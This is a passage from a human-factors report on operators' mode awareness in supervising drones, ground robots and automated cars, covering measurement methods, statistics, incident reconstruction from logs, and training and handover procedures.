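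That evidence doesn't establish how well SAGAT measures mode awareness. An operator who doesn't remember the mode but checks its label before every command would fail the questions asked during a pause and still be safe. Another might answer every question correctly and then send a command without checking the mode. It makes sense to combine a few questions with a record of the commands operators give.

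Eye tracking is better at showing that an operator doesn't know the current mode than that they do. Most operators in the French ground-robot experiment never looked at the battery icon, so they can't have read it, but many of the 747-400 pilots looked at a mode label and didn't respond to it. Self-ratings are least reliable when operators are most confused. The students who followed a robot arm without realising that it had taken over would presumably have rated their awareness highly.

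A tester can also ask a question that the operator answers by looking. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, told five military helicopter pilots in a simulator to look at a particular uncrewed aircraft on a map, and timed how long their eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds when the pilots had two aircraft, and between 0.54 and 0.80 seconds when they had three to seven. With only 59 measurements, none of the differences was statistically significant. Pilots who mixed up two aircraft tended to look first at one they had handled recently. The pilots had to know where an aircraft was but not its mode, so a tester who wanted to measure mode awareness could instead say "look at a vehicle that is flying home" and record where the operator looks first.

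### Measuring mode awareness in cars

Carmakers have a similar problem when one car offers two kinds of automation that feel alike. At Level 2 on the scale used by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road because the car may reach its limits without warning. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals the driver to take over.

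*Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020) defines mode awareness as knowing which system is active, how well it performs and what the driver's tasks are. It proposes measuring the driver's knowledge and behaviour separately.

For knowledge, drivers fill in a questionnaire after they have learned about the systems and again after they have driven. They describe each system's main features in their own words, match statements about limits and duties to the right system, and identify its icons and buttons. They also rate how well they think they know it. For behaviour, they drive a simulator in a fixed order:

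1. A short drive to get used to the car.
2. Manual driving, as a baseline.
3. Level 2, for 8 to 10 minutes.
4. Level 3, for the same time.
5. Level 2 again, ending with a silent failure in which the car goes straight on where the road bends.

The main measure is the attention ratio, the share of each drive that the driver spends looking at a given area, such as the road ahead. Drivers who know they are at Level 2 should watch the road about as much as they do when driving manually, and no less on the second Level 2 drive than on the first.

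*Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving* (Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of this kind with usable data from 45 participants. According to Kurpiers and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 89 per cent of the time in manual driving, 51 per cent on the first Level 2 drive and 18 per cent on the second. At the bend, only 16 per cent intervened before the car left the road, and 29 per cent had not taken over by the time it was completely off the road.

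The two papers interpret the falling attention differently, although Kurpiers worked on both. Kurpiers and colleagues present it as a typical loss of mode awareness. Feldhütter and colleagues, who also analysed interviews, had concluded that drivers looked away because they relied too much on a system that had worked well. The figures somewhat support the second reading. Attention had already fallen by 38 percentage points before anyone drove at Level 3, so switching between levels can't explain that part of the decline. The order of the drives was fixed, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later part.

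Kurpiers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their method. They recommend adding interviews and questionnaires on trust and sleepiness, because gaze alone can't distinguish a driver who has forgotten the mode from one who knows it but doesn't bother to watch. They have also used the design to test a reminder that depends on where the driver is looking. Such a reminder can raise the attention ratio by making drivers look up, whatever they believe about the mode.

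Another BMW study, *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness* (Forster, Geisel and colleagues, 2020), counted how often 49 drivers in a simulator worked on an optional side task. They were told they could do it whenever they felt safe. Drivers did more of the task at Level 3 than at Level 2, as they should if they knew the difference. Engagement also rose with practice at both levels until the third block of driving, so a test that covers only an operator's first few minutes would measure behaviour that is still changing.

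Much of this would carry over to uncrewed vehicles, including the two questionnaires, the manual baseline and the return to an earlier mode. The silent failure may be easier to stage with a robot. Kurpiers and colleagues rule out staging it on public roads, but a tester could make a real ground robot miss a turn at walking pace in an empty yard.

The attention ratio would need changing because a driver has one road to watch, while an operator with four vehicles has to look away from each of them most of the time. The tester could instead compare how often the operator checks a vehicle in two modes that need different amounts of supervision. For example, if the ground robot stops for obstacles on its stored route but not on its way back to base, an operator who knows this should check its video more often during the return. Work on the other three vehicles could replace the optional side task.

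### The US Army's questions and moving icons

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tried live questions and planted changes in two experiments for an Army research programme, each with 16 people. Participants ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with one aircraft and one ground robot. They identified targets for the aircraft, told the robot whether to continue or take another route when it stopped, and answered radio calls.

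During each mission, people heard four yes-or-no questions over the radio, such as whether the robot had needed rerouting, while the mission continued. Eight times per mission, a target icon on the map jumped two squares, and people pressed the space bar if they noticed. Half of these jumps happened while the robot's status bar was flashing to signal that the robot needed help.

In the first experiment, people detected 13 per cent of the jumps that coincided with the flashing bar and 35 per cent of those that did not. Detection of jumps that did not coincide with the bar fell from 42 to 28 per cent when the aircraft had 20 targets to identify instead of 10. The measure was therefore sensitive to both distraction and workload. The result also gives designers reason to worry that an alert about one vehicle could hide a change in another.

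In the second experiment, software took over target recognition halfway through some missions. It did so either every time or, in the adaptive version, only if the person had detected fewer than half of the first four jumps.

| Average | No help | Help every time | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps detected in the second half | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 30% | 58% | 66% |
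| Workload rating for the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People without help got only 30 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right, although guessing should get about half right. Unanswered questions may have counted as wrong, in which case the score partly reflects how busy people were. This is a risk with any question asked during a mission. The scores for the two kinds of help did not differ significantly, and Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that two questions per half-mission were too few to show a difference.

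Operators detected 15 percentage points more of the jumps with adaptive help than when the software helped every time. This difference is hard to explain and needs to be replicated, because nearly everyone received the same help. The software stepped in during 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as when it helped every time.

The icons marked targets, and the questions covered the map and the vehicles' progress, so the study did not measure mode awareness. A tester could easily adapt the technique to do so, for example by switching the quadcopter from HOLD to RETURN while another vehicle's alert is flashing.

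### Building a test for the four vehicles

A test for the bridge mission could follow these steps:

1. Choose transitions after which an operator who still believed in the old mode would do something wrong. Both battery limits, the geofence and a lost link qualify. Include a command that fails, such as a HOLD that the vehicle never confirms.
2. Write down the correct action for each transition, and the time allowed for it, before anyone takes the test.
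3. Hide the timing by varying the minute, the place and the vehicle.
4. Vary the workload. Start some transitions while the operator is only watching, and others while they are steering the ground robot through a doorway.
5. Include long periods, and some whole missions, in which nothing changes.
6. Score whether the operator detected the change separately from whether they acted correctly.

The third step is easy to get wrong outside a simulator. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (2020), the volume that contains both BMW papers, describes an experiment in which the automation always failed on the same stretch of a test track. After one run, drivers knew where to expect the failure. Side tasks that had strongly affected reaction times in the first simulator study had only a weak effect on the track, which the researchers attribute to the predictable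 location.

The fifth step identifies operators who report changes too readily. An operator who says "something has changed" every minute will appear to detect every transition. If an operator reports a change in nine of ten periods that contain one, and in eight of ten that don't, the tester learns almost nothing from those reports. Having to report changes also makes people look for them, so in some missions the tester should leave out the instruction to report and score only what operators do.

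Separate scores for detection and action suggest different remedies:

| | Correct action | Wrong action, or none when one was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the change | No remedy needed | Clearer explanation of what the mode does |
| Missed the change | A more noticeable signal, because the operator was lucky | A more noticeable signal |

Operators often do the right thing by luck in this kind of test. For example, an operator who is busy with the ground robot may correctly leave the quadcopter's stick alone during its return without knowing that it is flying home.

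### What 18 detections in 20 trials can show

Suppose 20 operators each meet one unexpected return, and 18 of them notice it. The detection rate is 90 per cent, but another 20 operators might do better or worse. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the result is

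(0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192 = 0.70 to 0.97

If 18 out of 20 operators detect a return, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. That result would not be enough to show that operators meet a contract requirement to detect at least 90 per cent of returns. Even with no misses, 35 operators would have to take the test before the lower end of the interval reached 90 per cent. If only 15 of the 20 also acted correctly, the interval for correct action would run from 53 to 89 per cent.

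The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 20 trials came from four operators with five trials each. Three operators might detect every change and the fourth only three out of five. The total is still 18, but 90 per cent describes none of them, and nobody knows which of them the next operator will resemble. Trials on one person tend to turn out alike because they share that person's habits, knowledge and eyesight. A common correction is

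effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.3, the 20 trials are worth 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 9. The interval then widens to roughly 58 to 98 per cent. Adding people therefore tells the tester more than adding the same number of trials on people already tested.

Repeating a trial with the same operator can't recreate a surprise, so observing 20 true surprises requires 20 operators. After one unexpected return, an operator will probably watch the battery, so later trials measure how well a forewarned person does. That is worth knowing, but it needs a separate score.

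Using several kinds of surprise helps only a little. In the simulator studies from the same volume on automated vehicles, the car could fail in two ways. The researchers thought that drivers who had experienced one kind of failure would start watching for the other, so they analysed only the first and third of the four failures in each drive. They hoped that by the third, drivers would have realised there was no pattern and gone back to watching for both.

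### Whether mode awareness is just a name for failure

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned the scientific standing of ideas like these, using complacency as their main example. They argued that researchers who use such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argued that no observation could prove the resulting explanations wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

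In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker repeats John Flach's earlier warning about circular reasoning. An investigator of the bridge incident could reason in the same circle by saying that the operator pushed the stick because of a loss of mode awareness, when the only evidence for the loss is that the operator pushed the stick. In Dekker's view, "loss of awareness" means only that investigators now know more than the people involved knew then.

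Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and that researchers can define each by how they measure it. They also argued that awareness is distinct from performance. An operator can know the quadcopter is flying home and still press the wrong button, or wrongly believe it is hovering and do no harm.

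The reply is convincing for experiments in which researchers measure awareness before the outcome is known, but it doesn't help an investigator who has only the accident as evidence. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a statistical summary of 87 studies, found that awareness and task performance were moderately related. This counts against the idea that awareness is just another word for good performance, because if it were, the two would be much more closely related. But the result concerns situation awareness in general, and showing the same for mode awareness might require a different measure.

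*Broken components versus broken systems*, a published response to Dekker, offers a different defence, arguing that his criticism applies to one account of situation awareness, in which a person has awareness and then loses it. On the alternative view, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. In the bridge case, an investigator taking this view would ask how the information about the battery limit reached the screen but went no further.

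Dekker's own accident work comes close to this. His human factors report on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, describes a design in which corrupted data could leave one part of the automation landing while another was still flying. He also criticises industry training for not giving crews an appropriate mental model of the automation. Nobody can observe a mental model directly either, so the dispute is partly about how much evidence such an idea needs before researchers can use it as an explanation.

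A tester can provide some of that evidence by testing a prediction. Shortly after the first quadcopter begins its return, the tester could ask operators what it is doing. Those who answer "hovering" should then push the stick far more often than those who answer "flying home". If both groups push it equally often, the question isn't measuring anything that matters for control. The question may itself alert operators, so the tester should also compare the actions of some operators who aren't asked.

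### Reconstructing a mistaken belief from logs

After an incident, it is too late to ask the operator which mode the system is in. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, offer a method for working out what happened. They define divergence as a mismatch, large enough to affect the outcome, between the system's actual state and what the operator assumes it to be. Their model follows information from its source, through the person's processing of it, to an assumption about the system. The investigator finds the step that failed, then traces its effects. Silva and Hansman applied the model to eleven accidents involving mode confusion. Eight involved confusion about the autothrottle, and in the other three the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground.

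Here is how an investigator might set out the bridge incident, with invented times:

| Time | Mode in the vehicle's log | Label in the screen recording | Operator's input | Belief that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:00 | Hold | HOLD | Points camera at the pier | Hovering |
| 10:12:05 | Return | HOLD | None | Hovering |
| 10:12:06 | Return | RETURN | None | Unknown |
| 10:12:11 | Return | RETURN | Pushes stick forward and turns camera back to the pier | Hovering, but blown off position |
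| 10:12:30 | Return | RETURN | Presses CANCEL | Flying home |

The divergence began at 10:12:05 and had ended by 10:12:30. The operator could not have known about the mode change for the first second because the new label had not reached the screen. The first input that suited the old mode better than the actual one came at 10:12:11.

The stick movement alone would prove little, because a forward push also speeds up the return and the operator might have wanted that. But the operator also turned the camera back to the pier at the same moment, which makes this unlikely. The screen recording shows that the RETURN label was displayed, but the logs don't show whether the operator failed to see it or saw it and didn't understand what it meant for the stick. An early interview might help. Without one, the investigator should report both possibilities, as the investigators of Korean Air Lines 007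 did.

The ground station and the vehicle should log events on a common clock. If the station's clock ran eight seconds behind the vehicle's, the stick push would appear at 10:12:03, before the return began, and would look like an ordinary correction during the hover. The station should also record when each message arrived, what the screen displayed, and every input, including those the vehicle rejected. The vehicle should record each new mode and what triggered the transition.

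The last column of the table is an inference, and Dekker's objection applies to it. Silva's thesis on the same model draws on established research into how people process information, including work by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT. An investigator can limit the circularity by filling in the other columns first and citing a specific entry for each belief. Where no entry supports a belief, as at 10:12:06, the investigator should enter "unknown".

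## Training and procedures for changes of control

An operator who reads RETURN but still expects the stick to work as it does in a hover needs to learn how it works in RETURN, or to follow a procedure that makes the mistake less likely. A brighter label won't help, because the operator has already read it.

### What to teach about each mode

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, list four things that airline pilots should learn about every autopilot mode. The first four rows of this table apply them to the first quadcopter's return. The other rows add what a robot operator needs for a change of control.

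| What to learn | Answer for the return |
|---|---|
| What the software controls | Path, height and speed, but not the camera |
| What data it uses | Satellite position and battery level |
| What target it pursues | The launch point, at a set height |
| What it does on reaching the target, or failing to | Lands on arrival, but doesn't steer round a hill in the way |
| What triggers it | Battery at 30 per cent, a lost link, the geofence or the return button |
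| Which failsafe can replace it | The locked return, at 15 per cent |
| What the controls do | A forward push speeds up the flight home, and CANCEL starts a hover |
| How to regain control | Press CANCEL before 15 per cent, then use the stick |

Teaching only the button presses would be quicker, but Mauro and colleagues argue that the automation may surprise pilots trained this way when conditions differ from those in the procedure.

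### What airline pilots could explain

Mauro and colleagues asked 202 airline pilots to explain, on paper, events in which a correctly working autopilot did something its crew didn't expect. They analysed 178 questionnaires. All 178 pilots explained the take-off event, and 89 explained each of the other events.

| Event | Explanation | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam it should turn onto | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle | 83% |
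| Aircraft climbs past a newly selected altitude | The autopilot was already in altitude capture and ignored the new setting | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn command just after take-off | The autopilot accepts turns only above a certain height | 48% |
| Aircraft doesn't join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Aircraft misses an altitude limit during descent | Its height, speed and position put the limit out of reach, and the computer doesn't always announce this | 21% |

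A pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam for the same reasons, which may be why most pilots understood that event. Manual flight has no equivalent of an autopilot that doesn't respond to a new altitude. The last two events also depend on data and calculations that pilots can't see.

Someone who has flown a quadcopter by hand can work out why it drifts in a gale, but can't work out that CANCEL stops working at 15 per cent. Most training time should go to rules like that one.

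Pilots' rank and flight hours had no significant relation to how well they explained the events, and neither did the source of their automation training. Captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418. Only eight pilots thought they knew little about automation.

Pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable gave better explanations overall. On the descent event, those who rated it as more complex also did better, as did those who rated it as more predictable. An instructor might therefore want trainees to see automation as complicated but governed by rules. The study doesn't show that teaching this view would help, because pilots may find the system predictable only once they understand it. The test was also written, with no displays to watch, and some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time.

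Instructors can turn the method into an exercise by showing trainees a recorded surprise and asking them to explain it.

### How long to practise

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) measured how people improved with practice on a simulated robot. Twenty people trained for 20 to 25 minutes. To finish training, they had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without collisions, while coping with sensor noise and a second task. They then did the same search mission five times. Ten chose when to switch between manual driving and autonomy, and the software could also switch for the other ten.

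| Average time, in seconds | First run | Fifth run | Experienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator could switch | 290.8 | 280.1 | 273 |
| Either could switch | 291.5 | 281.6 | 272 |

The gains were small but statistically significant. After about 75 minutes, participants had closed only 50 to 60 per cent of the gap to the experienced operator, who was one of the experimenters, and their times had not levelled off. Times within the operator-only group also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 23.8 seconds to 6.1.

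Training should probably end when trainees reach a standard, not after a fixed time. Chiou and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment that ended training after three successes in a row or after 15 minutes, because the time limit let people finish without the skill. They suggest tracking performance during training until it is steady, where practical.

The study didn't measure mode awareness, and faster driving doesn't show that it improved. Participants also knew that the noise and the second task were coming, so neither was a real surprise. In the group where either the operator or the software could switch modes, the number of switches fell from 6.0 to 3.7 per run, though this was significant only on a one-tailed test. Chiou and colleagues think people may have learned to rely on the software. The experienced operator switched five times and drove by hand for 41 per cent of the run,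 compared with 23 per cent for participants on their fifth run. Switching less may therefore reflect dependence on the automation rather than skill.

Practice can also distort experiments with novices. If everyone tries display A before display B, B may look about ten seconds faster even if the two are equally good. Chiou and colleagues now attribute part of the advantage of mixed initiative in their earlier simulator experiment to practice. They recommend varying the order and testing no more than three conditions on each person. Using a separate group for each condition avoids most of the problem but requires more people.

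### Call-outs, checklists and a second person

Airlines often require pilots to check each new mode label and say it aloud. The 737 crews in the simulator study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker often broke this rule, calling out only a minority of mode changes and usually speaking before they looked at the label. Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* that pilots never looked at about 40 per cent of the study's mode changes. Sarter puts the total at 418, while Mumaw and colleagues give 521.

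Call-outs are also a poor measure of awareness. A pilot who speaks before looking is announcing the mode they expect, which may be armed but not yet active. A pilot can also read a new label without saying it aloud, so silence doesn't prove that they missed the change.

For robots, a call-out could include a value that the operator has to read from the screen, as in "Quadcopter 1, RETURN, 24 per cent". That would make the call-out harder to say from expectation alone. This practice still needs testing, and crews should probably reserve it for changes in who is steering.

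A second person can catch what the first one misses, but only if they don't both miss the same things. According to Sarter, the flying pilots in Björklund's study looked at 56 per cent of mode changes and the monitoring pilots at 65 per cent. They therefore missed 44 and 35 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss

0.44 × 0.35 = 0.15, or 15 per cent

of the changes. If they tended to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 35 per cent.

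Some evidence suggests that pilots' attention moves together. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when flying pilots in Boeing 737 crews looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, monitoring pilots did the same. Other studies found differences between the roles. Sarter describes one in which monitoring pilots glanced at the mode labels every 4.1 seconds on average and flying pilots every 9.5. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that people in the monitoring role spread their gaze more widely.

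Two people working together can both be busy at once. In a French study that Sarter summarises, one pilot watched the vertical flight path for 22 seconds during a go-around while the other was setting the flaps. Neither noticed that the aircraft was leaving its course.

General teamwork may not be enough to prevent this. *Full-scale simulator experiment* (Zon, Neary and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial in which the fuel slowly overheated. Three of four crews seemed to miss a warning page until an alarm sounded six minutes later. The fourth crew noticed it early, although a training captain rated its teamwork as poor. Four crews are too few to show that teamwork doesn't matter, but assigning a specific duty is probably more useful than telling crew members to back each other up. In another study in Sarter's report, crews who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found an airspeed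 disagreement sooner. While the operator of the four vehicles steers one, a colleague could be responsible for checking the modes and batteries of the other three.

A transfer checklist can catch a mismatched lever before a planned handover, but not before an indirect transition, because nobody knows it is coming. People also skip checklists when they are in a hurry, as the pilot did at Nogales, so an automatic comparison of the control positions is safer.

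### Taking control from an automatic return

Suppose the first quadcopter is flying home with 24 per cent of its battery left and the operator wants one more photograph of the pier. The battery is falling by 3 percentage points a minute, so CANCEL will stop working in three minutes. This procedure is a proposal based on the rules for that aircraft:

1. **Confirm the vehicle.** Check that the selected name, map position and video all belong to Quadcopter 1.
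2. **Read the reason.** The battery is low, and the operator can cancel until 15 per cent. If there isn't time for the photograph, let the aircraft go home.
3. **Check the control positions.** Centre the stick. If it is still forward when the return ends, the aircraft will fly forward under manual control.
4. **Take control.** Press CANCEL once.
5. **Confirm the response.** Wait until the aircraft reports HOLD, then push the stick slightly to one side and watch it move. If it doesn't, centre the stick and read the mode again before trying anything else.
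6. **State the new mode and what will end it.** "Quadcopter 1 in HOLD. I'm steering. It goes home at 15 per cent."

The last step reminds the operator that control is temporary. It also informs a colleague and leaves a record if the station records sound.

The steps take time, so the crew needs a shorter version for emergencies. If the aircraft is about to hit a crane, the operator should confirm the vehicle, centre the stick, press CANCEL and steer away before reading the reason. Trainees should practise both versions, as well as deciding to let the return continue.

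The procedure has to match the vehicle. On a PX4 quadcopter with default settings, a large stick movement ends an ordinary return, so a test push in the fifth step could itself hand control to the operator. Operators of a mixed fleet need a separate card for each type of vehicle whose controls work differently.

### Retraining after a software update

A software update can change what a vehicle does without changing its labels. Suppose an update raises the limit at which the quadcopter's return locks from 15 to 20 per cent. An operator who has cancelled dozens of returns at 17 per cent will expect CANCEL to work again and has no reason to check, though a newcomer might. An update can also add information that nobody looks for, like the wind display that the Docklands crew didn't know about.

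Release notes may not show which changes matter, because programmers usually organise them by software component. A better way to find them is to compare the two versions as models. The analyst treats the old version as the operator's beliefs and the new one as the machine, then searches for sequences of events after which they differ. With the new limit, the shortest sequence is:

| Event | Old version | New version |
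|---|---|---|
| Start, at 21 per cent | Return | Return |
| Battery reaches 20 per cent | Return | Locked return |
| Operator presses CANCEL | Hold | Locked return |

Each difference then needs a suitable response:

- If only the wording or position of a label has changed, a short briefing and a look at the new screen should be enough.
- If a trigger, limit or failsafe priority has changed, operators should meet the new transition in a simulator without knowing when it will start.
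- If a control now does something else, operators should practise until they stop using the old action, including while they are busy with another vehicle.

One correct attempt isn't enough to show that an operator has stopped using the old rule. Someone who still falls back on it half the time has a one in eight chance of getting three attempts in a row right. A repeat test a few weeks later would help show whether the old habit has come back.

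Until everyone has retrained, the crew should keep using the old software version if that is safe. If the crew updated only one of two quadcopters, the same button would have different limits on two aircraft that look identical. The ground station could also store which version each operator has trained on and warn them when they select a vehicle running a different one.

### Training as an excuse for poor design

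A manufacturer can respond to almost any mode error by adding a paragraph to the manual. This costs little, leaves the product unchanged and makes the next error look like the operator's fault. Similarly, the Flight Safety Foundation wrote in 2008 that earlier remedies for mode problems had consisted mainly of policies, procedures and training while the industry waited for new design standards and better cockpits.

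Training also has limits. In the French ground-robot experiment, most participants missed signals they had learned shortly before. In Mauro and colleagues' study, pilots who had completed airline training still couldn't explain common events.

But some transitions can't be removed, because batteries run down, hills block radio links, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while its operator decides what to do. Mauro and colleagues argue more broadly that designers can't greatly simplify cockpit automation because it has to handle a complicated environment with little help from pilots. That is a good reason to have many rules, but it doesn't justify hiding which rule is in force.

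The objection is therefore right about only some lessons. Operators will need to be taught that a quadcopter must go home before its battery runs out, whatever its design. But a second label would remove the need to teach them how to tell an ordinary return from a locked one when both read RETURN. For each rule that operators must memorise, an assessor can ask the manufacturer why the software can't enforce it or the screen can't display it. If the only reason is cost, the assessor should treat the lesson as a temporary measure and ask when the design will change.
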